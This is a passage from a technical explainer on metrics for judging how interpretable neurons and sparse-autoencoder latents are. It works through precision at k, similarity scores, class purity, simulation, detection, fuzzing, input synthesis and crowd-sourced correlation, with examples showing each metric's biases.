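Another option is to have a language model write texts that fit the description, as Huang and colleagues did, and count how many activate the neuron. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that scores based on generated text are lower for descriptions that are too broad. This makes them a good complement to precision at k. If the description is "mentions a US state", most of the texts will be about other states, such as Ohio and Texas, so few will activate the Colorado neuron. But the estimate depends on what the model writes. If asked for texts about Colorado, it may write mostly about mountains and skiing and omit the court records and sports results that make up much of a real corpus.

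### Do weak activations matter?

A precision of 0.40 would be less worrying if the network hardly used the activations outside the top 50. Measuring this requires changing the neuron's activation, since a network may carry information it doesn't use. Huang and colleagues took prompts like "The year after 2023 is", replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that single neurons had this effect, even neurons with well-scored descriptions. But this is a demanding test, because a network could easily represent a year across many neurons.

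Oikarinen and Weng asked how much of a neuron's effect comes from its top examples. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one neuron at a time, and recorded the effect on accuracy and on loss, a measure of prediction error, for every picture in a set of 50,000. They averaged the two effects to get the neuron's impact on each picture. Top Impact is the share of the total impact that comes from the pictures with the highest activations:

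Top Impact = (sum of impacts on the top pictures) / (sum of impacts on all pictures)

Both sums add up the sizes of the impacts, regardless of sign. If every picture's impact were the same size, the top 10% of pictures would account for 10% of the total.

| Pictures included | Average share of total impact | Impact per picture, compared with the average picture |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.258% | 8.6 times |
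| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.522% | 7.6 times |
| Top 2% | 10.22% | 5.1 times |
| Top 10% | 31.42% | 3.1 times |
| Top 50% | 77.46% | 1.5 times |

A picture in the top 15 has far more impact than an average one, but 15 pictures are too few to account for much of the total impact. Impact is also more concentrated in later layers. The top 10% of pictures accounted for 39% of the impact in the last group of layers but only 12% in the first layer, where an equal share would be 10%.

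These figures may overstate the importance of weak activations. Because the sums ignore signs, thousands of tiny changes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Setting a neuron to zero also removes its normal background level, which may disturb later layers even when that level carries no information about the picture.

Tigges and colleagues got a much more favourable result for strong activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts, so its MLP blocks consist of many groups of neurons, called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token. In each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts being used and set the other 92.2% to zero, all at the same time. The loss rose by only 2.9%. Because the neurons were removed together, small effects that Top Impact adds up could partly cancel, which may explain some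 of the difference between the two studies. The models also do very different jobs.

The 92.2% excludes one expert that runs on every token, which Tigges and colleagues didn't touch. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when that expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together would reduce the necessary share to 12%. inneratom-ai also measured the share of neurons that 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% for the smallest model to 21.5% for the largest. The result for Qwen is therefore real, but the exact percentage doesn't apply to other models.

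The experiment also ranks different neurons' activations on the same token, while precision at k ranks one neuron's activations across many inputs. A neuron whose activations are always small could therefore lose even its strongest ones, and a neuron with large activations could keep many that are typical for that neuron.

Tigges and colleagues' other finding, that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, is more useful to a reader of top examples, but it doesn't justify stopping at 50. Suppose each of the million excerpts has 100 tokens, and the Colorado neuron passes the cut-off on five tokens in each of its 10,000 activating excerpts. Those 50,000 tokens are 0.05% of the 100 million total, so all of them are well inside the top 3%, including those in the 6,000 excerpts that don't mention Colorado.

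Ignoring the very weakest activations is easier to justify. Templeton and colleagues report that setting low latent activations to zero can make descriptions fit better without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse. How far up the range this holds would have to be tested for each model. An experiment could keep only a neuron's top 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 3% of activations in turn and measure how much of its effect remains each time. This would show how far down the list a description needs to fit.

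## Measuring similarity among top examples without a description

A low precision at k may result from a poor description rather than from the neuron itself, as with the failed descriptions of Llama's neuron 8883. Some researchers avoid this problem by measuring whether a unit's top examples belong together without naming what they share. Paulo and Belrose argue that a latent can be interpretable even if its meaning doesn't fit in a few words, as long as a person can tell intuitively which new examples belong.

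### Matching new images to old ones

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on GoogLeNet, an image model, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. People saw the nine images that activated a unit most strongly and the nine that activated it most weakly. They then saw two new images, one from each extreme, and picked the one they thought activated the unit strongly. They were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they saw only one strongly activating image and no weak ones, accuracy fell to 73%.

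In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the test on 767 units from nine image models, with about 30 people per unit. Accuracy was about 80%. Neither larger models nor larger training sets improved accuracy, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old.

These percentages don't show how many units have a single pattern. Suppose half of a unit's strongest images show cats, the other half show cars, and its weakest images are all blank walls. A person who sees a new cat and a new wall will easily choose the cat, so this polysemantic unit could get a perfect score. The person could also choose correctly by matching the new wall to the weakest images. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and couldn't explain how the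 participants had done it.

The new images also come from the extremes. When Zimmermann and colleagues took them from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead, accuracy dropped sharply, and the units that had been easiest before didn't reliably keep a high accuracy. Success on this test, like a high precision at k, is therefore weak evidence about the activations just below the very top of the range.

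### Replacing the person with a similarity model

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced the Machine Interpretability Score, which gives the same task to DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look. For each new image q, the method calculates:

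D(q) = average similarity of q to the nine strong images − average similarity of q to the nine weak images

If q₊ is the new image that activates the unit strongly and q₋ the one that activates it weakly, the probability of a correct choice is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α[D(q₊) − D(q₋)]))

The score is the average of p over 20 such tasks. The constant α sets how far p moves from 0.5 for a given difference in similarity. The paper gives α as 0.16, but DreamSim's similarities can't exceed 1, so multiplying by 0.16 would keep every score below about 0.66. Since some units scored 0.99, the method presumably divides by 0.16. In that case, if D is 0.20 for the strong image and −0.05 for the weak one, p is 1/(1 + e^(−0.25/0.16)), or about 0.83.

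Across the units from the 2023 study, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. That is close to the maximum, since chance variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. For averages over whole models, the correlation was 0.98. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to pick the untested units they expected to be the 42 easiest and 42 hardest in each of two models, then tested 236 new people on them. People did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard.

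They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Models that classified images more accurately tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). Units in deeper and wider layers tended to score higher.

One network scored above chance before training, apparently because its units responded to colour. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replace them with more complex ones. If so, the decline may partly reflect how the score works, since pictures that share a complex idea often look less alike than those that share a colour.

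### Comparing every pair of images

In an exploratory test, the Machine Interpretability Score showed no systematic difference between a layer's original units and sparse autoencoder latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* found a large difference with another measure, the MonoSemanticity score. It uses an image encoder, a model that turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity of two embeddings, s, is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each unit's activations, a, are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the score is a weighted average over all pairs of different images:

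MS = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

Suppose a collection has four images with rescaled activations of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The first two show parrots and have a similarity of 0.9. The third shows a ruler and has a similarity of 0.1 to each parrot image. The score is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1)/(0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.48. The formula printed in the original paper divides by the number of pairs instead, which would give 0.14. That version would give every rarely active latent a score near zero, but the paper reports scores as high as 1.00. *Beyond the Hard Budget* prints the version used here.

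To check the score against human judgement, people in the original study looked at the top 16 images for each of two units and chose the set that looked more similar and focused. The majority chose the unit with the higher score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement was 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and over 90% when they differed the most.

The ordinary neurons in CLIP averaged 0.0135, and the average for latents ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, depending on the layer and the autoencoder. Some of this gap probably comes from the rescaling. Most latents are zero on most images, so those images get no weight. An ordinary neuron can have negative activations, and rescaling sets the most negative one to 0, so a typical image ends up near the middle of the range. Suppose a neuron's top 50 images have a rescaled activation of 1 and the other 49,950 have 0.5. The pairs within the top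 50 then get about 0.0004% of the total weight, so the score would hardly change even if those 50 images were identical. This may be why the ordinary neurons' scores varied so little, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 or less.

The score also depends heavily on the encoder. The 0.0135 was measured with DINOv2, but with CLIP the same neurons averaged 0.48. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, explain that some encoders place all images close together. In their tests, the average similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3, a newer version of DINO. A score of 0.5 could therefore be excellent with one encoder and no better than random images with another. Reporting the average similarity of random pairs would help, as reporting the base rate does for precision at k.

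Embeddings work less well for text. Paulo and Belrose tested whether excerpts that activate a latent are closer to each other than to excerpts that don't. The method did best on the strongest activations. Overall, the latents' scores correlated at only 0.48 with how well people could pick out the excerpt that didn't belong. Paulo and Belrose think the main problem is that an embedding summarises the whole excerpt and captures little about the activating token. The latent that responds to the word "trainers" in texts on unrelated topics would probably score badly, although its pattern is obvious.

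### Class purity as precision with a fixed list

If every image in the collection already has a label, no encoder is necessary. Class purity uses the labels directly:

Purity = (activating images in the commonest class) / (all activating images)

Purity is precision at k with three choices made in advance. The description must be one of the dataset's class names, the dataset's labels replace the judge, and k is the number of images that activate the latent. If someone counted only the top 20 images and 18 of them were koalas, purity and precision at 20 would both be 0.90.

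The fixed list prevents anyone from inventing a vague description to fit the examples, but it also penalises latents whose patterns aren't on the list. ImageNet, for example, has more than a hundred dog breeds as separate classes and no class for dogs in general, so a latent that responded equally to every dog and to nothing else would have a purity below 0.01. Purity is also limited for latents that activate on many images, because the validation set has only 50 images per class. A latent that activates on 500 images can't score above 0.10, while one that activates on a single image always scores 1.

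In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, standard autoencoders trained on CLIP had an average purity of 0.22 at the sparsest setting, or 0.29 when stronger activations counted for more. These figures depend too much on ImageNet's classes to estimate how many latents people can understand, but are more useful for comparing autoencoders on the same images.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2025) also uses fixed labels but compares the whole range of activations for each label. Suppose a neuron's activation is always near 2 on sports news and near 5 on business news. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the neuron's purity is 0.5, since both activate it. The paper's measure would be close to its maximum of 1, because the topic can be identified from the activation alone. The measure therefore gives a high score to a neuron that distinguishes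 topics, even if the neuron responds to all of them.

### Comparing images by their active latents

In July 2026, Filus and Pokuciński proposed a score that needs neither labels nor a separate encoder. They named it after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who modelled similarity as a matter of shared and distinctive features. In their Tversky Monosemanticity Score, an image's features are the autoencoder latents that it activates above their average level in training. For two images with feature sets A and B, the similarity is:

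T = shared / (shared + α × only in A + β × only in B)

They set α and β to 1, which makes T equal to the intersection over union of the two sets. If two images each activate ten latents and have four of them in common, T is 4/(4 + 6 + 6), or 0.25. A latent's score is the average of T over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

The Tversky score mostly agreed with the embedding score when the encoder was DINOv3, with correlations above 0.75 for 16 of 18 autoencoders. With CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. In one case where the two scores disagreed, a latent's top images were a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. Its embedding score was about 0.3, higher than that of a latent with a less mixed set of images, but its Tversky score was only 0.05.

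The Tversky score is also biased, because any two images that activate a latent share at least that latent. If an autoencoder allows ten active latents per image, T can't be lower than 1/19, or about 0.05. If it allows 64, the minimum is 1/127, or about 0.008. Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores for one type of autoencoder when it allowed only ten active latents, but some of that advantage comes from the formula. Latents that always activate together also raise each other's scores, whether or not their images have anything else in common.

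### Two hard cases

A neuron might respond when one object is much larger than a similar object beside it. Its top images could show an elephant with a calf, a lorry next to a toy lorry, and a cathedral beside a model of itself. Another neuron might respond to a level horizon, but its top 50 images could all be beaches because beaches have the clearest horizons in the collection.

| Measure | Size-contrast neuron | Horizon neuron |
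|---|---|---|
| Matching task with a person | High only if the person notices the relation | High, even if the person thinks the pattern is "beach" |
| Machine Interpretability Score | Near 0.5 | High |
| Embedding score | Near the average for random pairs | High if weaker examples are beaches too |
| Class purity of the top 50 | 0.02 if every image is from a different class | 1 if every image has the label "seashore" |
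| Tversky score | Low, unless other latents respond to the same relation | High, because latents for sand and sea are active too |
| Precision at 50 with the correct description | Can reach 1 | Can reach 1 |

A written description does much better on the size-contrast neuron, because a judge can check a relation between objects that look nothing alike. Language models have similar neurons. The examples for the Llama neuron that promotes "John" are on unrelated topics, but the description "the next word is likely to be John" fits them. People may find such neurons hard too. Borowski and colleagues noticed that difficult units often had varied images, or images with several things in common and no indication of which one mattered.

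On the horizon neuron, precision at 50 is no better than the similarity scores, since "beach" would also get a perfect 1. But someone can test a description on other images, while they wouldn't know which images to try from a similarity score alone. If the neuron responds to a desert horizon but not to a beach photographed from above, "beach" is wrong.

Descriptions work less well than similarity scores when people can recognise a pattern, such as a particular texture or curve, but can't easily put it into words, or when the writer misses the pattern or the judge doesn't know enough to apply the description. A vague description can also inflate precision at k, but it doesn't affect a similarity score.

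The two kinds of measure are therefore most useful together. If a neuron's examples are very similar but its precision at k is low, the description probably needs rewriting. If precision is high but the examples are no more alike than random ones, the neuron may respond to an abstract relation, or the description may be so broad that it fits almost anything.

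## Testing a description by predicting activations

If a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, it should activate on a new text about Colorado but not on one about Peru. In several tests, a person or a language model reads the description and predicts when the neuron will be active. Researchers then score the description by comparing these predictions with the neuron's real activations.

### Simulation

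Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons on a large scale in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and showed GPT-4 the five excerpts that activated each neuron most. GPT-4 wrote a description of the neuron. It then simulated the neuron by predicting, from the description alone, an activation for every token in a set of excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

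Suppose the description is "mentions Colorado", and two different neurons read the same five words:

| | The | ski | season | in | Colorado | Correlation with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | |
| Neuron A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.97 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.39 |

Precision at k counts this excerpt as a success for both neurons because it mentions Colorado. Simulation shows that Colorado is a poor description of neuron B, which responds mainly to skiing. But simulation is scored by correlation, which ignores scale, so a simulator whose predictions are all ten times too high gets the same score as if they were the right size.

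Most of the descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI published one for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, and only about 0.6% scored at least 0.8. The average in one layer was 0.147, according to *Automated Interpretability*, Bau Lab's course notes on the study. Bills and colleagues got an average of 0.718 in the same layer by starting with random mixtures of neurons, describing each one, and then changing the mixture so that its activations moved closer to the simulator's predictions. A high simulation score can therefore come from the choice of unit as well as from a good description.

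The score also depends on the choice of excerpts. If a neuron is active on only 1% of excerpts, a random sample gives a simulator very little activity to predict, so researchers usually mix top examples with random ones. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that this saves money but biases the score.

The bias can be very large. Across the million excerpts in the earlier example, "mentions Colorado" had a correlation of only 0.27 with the neuron. Now take just the top 50, of which 45 mention Colorado, and add 50 random excerpts. Typically, none of the random ones will activate the neuron and one will mention Colorado. (Simulation works on tokens, but whole excerpts are easier to count.) Of the 100 excerpts, 50 are active, 46 fit the description and 45 do both:

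r = (100 × 45 − 50 × 46) / √(50 × 46 × 50 × 54) ≈ 0.88

The neuron and the description are the same, but the mixture leaves out nearly all of the 6,000 excerpts that activate the neuron without mentioning Colorado, and nearly all of the 16,000 that mention Colorado without activating it. Even the description "mentions a US state" scores about 0.77 on this kind of mixture, compared with 0.10 across the corpus.

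EleutherAI gives a similar example of a latent that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" can still get a high simulation score, because the set is unlikely to include an excerpt about, say, a bus stop.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this compute is wasted when the method is applied to sparse autoencoder latents. A latent is zero on almost every token, so the main thing to predict is whether it is active at all. They therefore asked the model yes-or-no questions instead of having it produce numbers.

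In detection, a judge reads a description and five excerpts, then marks each excerpt 1 if it should activate the latent or 0 if it shouldn't. Any number of the five may be activating, so the judge can't work by elimination. It also can't see which tokens are active. Over 40 rounds, the judge sees 100 excerpts that activate the latent, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 random excerpts that don't.

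Fuzzing is similar, but some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the judge decides whether the description fits them. In EleutherAI's version, every excerpt activates the latent. Five out of seven have the correct tokens marked, and the other two have random tokens marked. A judge that accepts everything would be right 71% of the time, so EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two kinds of excerpt and would be 0.5 for that judge.

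Both tests are still in use. Korznikov and colleagues used detection in 2026 to compare ordinary and restricted latents, and Heap and colleagues used fuzzing to compare trained and random networks.

Detection is good at catching descriptions that fit only the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, whose top examples are nearly all about buffers, including buffer zones, chemical buffers and buffering video. A language model that saw only those examples described the latent as responding to the concept of a buffer. Its precision at k would probably be close to 1. But the latent also activates on "buffets", "Civil War Buffs", the goalkeeper Buffon and Buffy the vampire slayer. The buffer description scored 0.74 on detection, while a description that was written from the whole activation range and mentioned buffs and Buffy scored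 0.93.

Giving the writer examples from the whole activation range doesn't always improve the description. For another latent, the description written from the top examples was about food and leftovers, and it scored 0.89. The description written from the whole range was a vague sentence about words near prepositions and articles, and it scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Fuzzing and detection sometimes give the same description very different scores. "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It correctly described the activating tokens, such as "is" in a sentence about correct syntax, but such verbs are so common that it was useless for picking out excerpts. A description of web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. A judge can accept a marked web address and reject marked ordinary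 words without identifying which part of the address activates the latent, but simulation requires predicting that part.

Fuzzing also depends on judges noticing when the wrong tokens are marked. In EleutherAI's early experiments, judges mostly missed these errors, even though the wrong tokens were random. Fuzzing looked better in the 2024 paper, where people rated how well 81 descriptions fit individual excerpts. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. But these ratings measure fit, so they are weak evidence that any of the tests would catch a description that is too broad.

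Paulo and colleagues also tried scoring descriptions without a judge. They used the description as a search query and checked whether a small embedding model ranked activating excerpts above the others. Scoring 100,000 latents this way would cost about $50, but the scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the human ratings.

### Easy and difficult negatives

Detection accuracy depends heavily on the negatives, the excerpts that don't activate the neuron. Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random excerpt usually has nothing in common with the activating ones, and almost any relevant description is enough to rule it out.

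The Colorado neuron shows how this can favour the wrong description. "Mentions Colorado" fits 40% of its activating excerpts and 1.6% of the others. "Mentions a US state" fits 60% and 19.6%. In a test with 100 activating excerpts and 100 negatives, a judge who applied the descriptions perfectly would get these average accuracies:

| Negatives | "Mentions Colorado" | "Mentions a US state" |
|---|---|---|
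| 100 random | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 50 random, 50 that mention only other states | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With random negatives, the broader description scores slightly higher than the narrower one, although its F1 over the whole corpus is only 0.06, compared with 0.27. Activating excerpts make up half of the test but only 1% of the corpus. Fitting 20 more of them therefore raises the broader description's test score considerably, while the test includes far fewer false alarms than the description would cause across the corpus.

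When half of the negatives are near misses, the broader description does no better than chance. Near misses are hard to find for a neuron nobody understands yet. Paulo and colleagues suggest using excerpts that activate a similar latent, meaning one whose output weights point in nearly the same direction. They cite two studies in which a significant fraction of descriptions couldn't distinguish between similar latents. EleutherAI tried this but left the results out of its main findings because it hadn't fully accounted for latents that activate together. It also proposes replacing the activating word with a synonym that doesn't activate the latent.

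A score on near misses is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on which near misses are used. If 50 of the negatives mentioned Colorado without activating the neuron, the description "mentions Colorado" would score only 0.45. Neither 0.70 nor 0.45 estimates how often the description is right in ordinary text. Near misses are more useful for choosing between two descriptions of the same neuron.

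### Writing new inputs

A corpus may contain too few near misses to be useful. Input synthesis avoids this problem by generating texts or pictures that fit the description and counting how many activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues used this method to test GPT-4's descriptions.

EleutherAI asked a language model to write ten texts for each of 300 descriptions of latents. For many descriptions, the texts failed to activate the latent. The description may have been incomplete, or the model may have written poor texts. For example, if a latent activates on "stop" only after "don't", a model given the description "the word 'stop'" has no reason to include "don't". But if the model happens to write "don't stop" every time, the incomplete description will pass.

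Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, apply the idea to image models. They first discard neurons that show no clear preference, keeping those whose 99th-percentile activation is large compared with their median. For each remaining neuron they take the top 20 pictures, crop them to the active region, sort the crops into clusters and choose two phrases for each cluster. An image generator makes pictures from each phrase. The activation rate is then:

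activation rate = (generated pictures with activation above T) / (all generated pictures)

T is the level that only 1% of the real pictures exceed. This is a form of recall, measured on generated pictures.

One neuron in the study had two candidate descriptions, both based on its top pictures. "Curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" had 0.26. The second description is clearly worse, but its rate is still 26 times the rate for random real pictures, perhaps because some of the generated dogs with beards also had curly coats.

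Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86% for neurons in ResNet-50, compared with 58% for the next-best method. But their method discards any description that scores below the initial average and then averages the rest. With only the two descriptions above, it would drop the one that scored 0.26 and report 0.98 instead of 0.62. Without this step the average was 73%, and without any of the method's three main steps it was 46%, lower than the next-best method's. Knowing which descriptions to discard is useful, but much of the 86% comes from discarding them, and only some of it from writing better ones.

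A poor image generator can also cause a low score. On a model trained on satellite images, the average fell to 75%, and CLIP-Dissect, a rival method, fell from 57% to 43%. The generated pictures differed visibly from real satellite images in perspective and texture, so a neuron that responds to real farmland may not respond to a generated picture of it.

Input synthesis catches descriptions that are too broad but tends to miss those that are too narrow. For example, every text about Aspen might activate the Colorado neuron, so "mentions Aspen" could pass this test even though its precision at 50 is very low.

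### Asking people about the whole range

Oikarinen's *Beyond Top Activations* uses crowd workers to measure the correlation between a description and a neuron over the full range of activations. A worker sees a description and 15 pictures and selects the ones that fit. Correlation passes both the missing-labels and extra-labels tests, but measuring it with three workers for each of the 50,000 pictures in a standard ImageNet set would cost about $600 per description.

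Most of that money would buy almost no information. Correlation is the average, over all pictures, of this product:

(activation − mean activation) / (its standard deviation) × (label − mean label) / (its standard deviation)

The label is 1 if the picture fits the description and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the description is "koala" and 50 of the 50,000 pictures show one. If a picture's activation is five standard deviations above the mean, the product of its standardized activation and standardized label is about 158 if the picture shows a koala and −0.16 if it doesn't. The result therefore depends mostly on a few dozen pictures, and a random sample of 180 would contain no koalas about 84% of the time.

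Oikarinen uses importance sampling to choose which pictures to show the workers. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimates which pictures fit the description. A picture's chance of being shown is proportional to the size of its estimated contribution to the correlation. One draw in five is made at random, without SigLIP's estimates, in case SigLIP missed a picture that fits.

This sample contains far too many pictures that probably show koalas, so Oikarinen corrects for this by weighting the answers. If a picture was 100 times as likely as usual to be chosen, its answer counts a hundredth as much. The random draws give every picture at least a fifth of its usual chance of being chosen, so no answer counts more than five times as much as usual. This method, called importance sampling, reduces the number of pictures needed by a factor of about 13.

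The workers' mistakes are the other source of expense. They gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time, and when very few pictures fit a description, mistaken acceptances can easily outnumber correct ones. Majority voting needs many workers per picture to fix this. Oikarinen instead uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a picture fits. If y out of m workers say yes, η is their error rate and p is the probability before anyone has answered:

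P(fits) = p(1 − η)^y η^(m−y) / [p(1 − η)^y η^(m−y) + (1 − p)η^y (1 − η)^(m−y)]

With p = 0.05 and η = 0.23, the probability that the picture fits is only 0.15 after two yeses out of three, and 0.66 after three out of three. A majority vote would count the picture as a definite match in both cases. The starting probability can also come from SigLIP. If that probability is 0.90, two yeses out of three raise it to 0.97.

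The formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently. A picture of a wombat could mislead all three workers, and the calculated confidence would then be too high.

Bayesian aggregation cuts the number of ratings needed per picture to about a third. Together, the two techniques make a study about 40 times cheaper. Oikarinen tested 1,000 descriptions, from five methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two image models, for $2,160 instead of about $90,000. For each description, three workers rated each of 180 pictures. The estimates still have an expected error of about 20%, so a correlation of 0.20 would typically be off by about 0.04.

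Linear Explanations, Oikarinen and Weng's method, scored highest. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, and chooses the concepts to match all of the neuron's activations. In this study it could use only one concept per neuron. Oikarinen thinks it scored highest because the other methods focus on the highest activations. Two methods that use large language models to write more elaborate descriptions did no better than simpler methods, partly because their descriptions were too specific.

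This ranking is less independent than it looks, because Linear Explanations learns from SigLIP's labels and SigLIP also supplied the study's starting probabilities. In a smaller first version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) give results with and without SigLIP's probabilities. With SigLIP's probabilities, Linear Explanations led by 0.21 to 0.18 on ResNet-50. With the same starting probability for every picture, it led by 0.18 to 0.16, a gap that could be partly chance, and the runner-up was one of the two methods that use a large language model. It also led both ways on the other image model. So Linear Explanations is probably the best of the five methods, but by less than the main results suggest.

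The best average correlations were only about 0.2. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because a yes-or-no label can't capture differences in how strongly a neuron responds. Limiting each description to one concept also lowers scores for neurons that respond to several patterns. With SigLIP as the judge for the second model, Linear Explanations' score rose from 0.30 to 0.35 when it used an average of 1.8 concepts per neuron.

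SigLIP may also be good enough to replace the workers in many cases. Its error when used alone was only about 15% higher than the human study's, and it costs almost nothing to run.

### Tests on a 2026 language model

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used detection, simulation and input synthesis to test descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents had written the descriptions after running experiments on the neurons, rather than only reading their top examples.

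Their judge's 95% accuracy at detection against random text is strong, but the judge could still raise many false alarms across a whole corpus. Suppose it is right on 95% of activating excerpts and 95% of the others, and a neuron is active on 10,000 of a million excerpts. The judge would flag 9,500 of those 10,000, but also 49,500 of the other 990,000, so only 16% of the flagged excerpts would activate the neuron. The share would be higher if most of the judge's errors were missed activations instead.

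Tigges and colleagues measured how useful simulated activations were to the model, as well as how well they correlated with the real ones. Switching a neuron off, or ablating it, makes the model's predictions worse. Using simulated activations in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the recoverable damage. Bills and colleagues had also experimented with scoring descriptions by ablation in 2023. Unlike correlation, this kind of score gives little weight to errors that barely affect the network's output. However, the 73% applies only where activations are high, so a description could score well and still be wrong about the neuron's weaker activations.

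For input synthesis, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That would be very hard with a wrong description but easier with an incomplete one, since a writer can pack a text with far more of a pattern than ordinary prose contains. For example, a paragraph that names Aspen in every sentence might activate the Colorado neuron more strongly than anything in the corpus. Exceeding the corpus maximum also takes only one successful text, whereas an activation rate includes the failures too.

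These results don't settle how well the descriptions would work on unusual text. OpenAI warned in 2023 that high-scoring descriptions from its own work might fail on text unlike the test text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one reason to study these models is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations they haven't met before. Random web text is a poor sample of those situations.

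A description can also predict a neuron's activations well but leave out its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap found that the automated description of the Llama neuron that promotes "John", which is based on when the neuron activates, doesn't mention John. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes a model write words related to reputation, although no simple description explains when it is active. For such cases, they strengthen the latent while the model writes, then measure how much easier it is for a judge to guess the description from the resulting text. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some latents that look uninterpretable from their inputs may have a clear effect on the output.

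### Comparing the tests

Costs in the table are per description. The costs for model judges come from Paulo and colleagues and are 2024 prices for Llama 70B with 100 excerpts. The costs for people use the rate in *Beyond Top Activations*, 0.4 cents per rating.

| Test | What it samples | What it rewards | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 50 | The top 50 examples | Fitting the strongest activations | Descriptions that are too broad; weaker activations | $0.20 with one crowd worker |
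| Simulation | Usually top and random excerpts, token by token | Predicting the right tokens and their relative strengths | Broad descriptions, if near misses are rare; most weaker activations | $0.04 to $0.19 |
| Detection | Activating excerpts of all strengths, plus negatives | Recognising the right kind of text | Which token matters; broad descriptions, if the negatives are random | $0.006 |
| Fuzzing | Activating excerpts with right or wrong tokens marked | Recognising the right kind of token | The context a token needs; bad markings, if the judge is lenient | $0.007 |
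| Input synthesis | New texts or pictures that fit the description | Descriptions whose examples reliably activate the neuron | Descriptions that are too narrow; anything the generator doesn't think of or can't draw | Varies with the generator and the number of inputs |
| Correlation with importance sampling | The full activation range, with more of the informative pictures | Fitting the activating pictures and few others | Fits that SigLIP overlooks, in a small sample; ideas that need an expert judge | $2.16 with three crowd workers |
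| Replacing real activations with simulated ones | High activations, in Goodfire's version | Predictions that preserve the model's performance | Errors at lower activations | Simulation, plus extra runs of the model |

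## Why estimates of the share of interpretable neurons differ

Two 2023 studies found that hardly any neurons in the models they tested made sense to the person or program judging them. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in a much larger model have one main job. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two.) These studies counted different things, and newer models may well be easier to understand too.

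### What each figure counted

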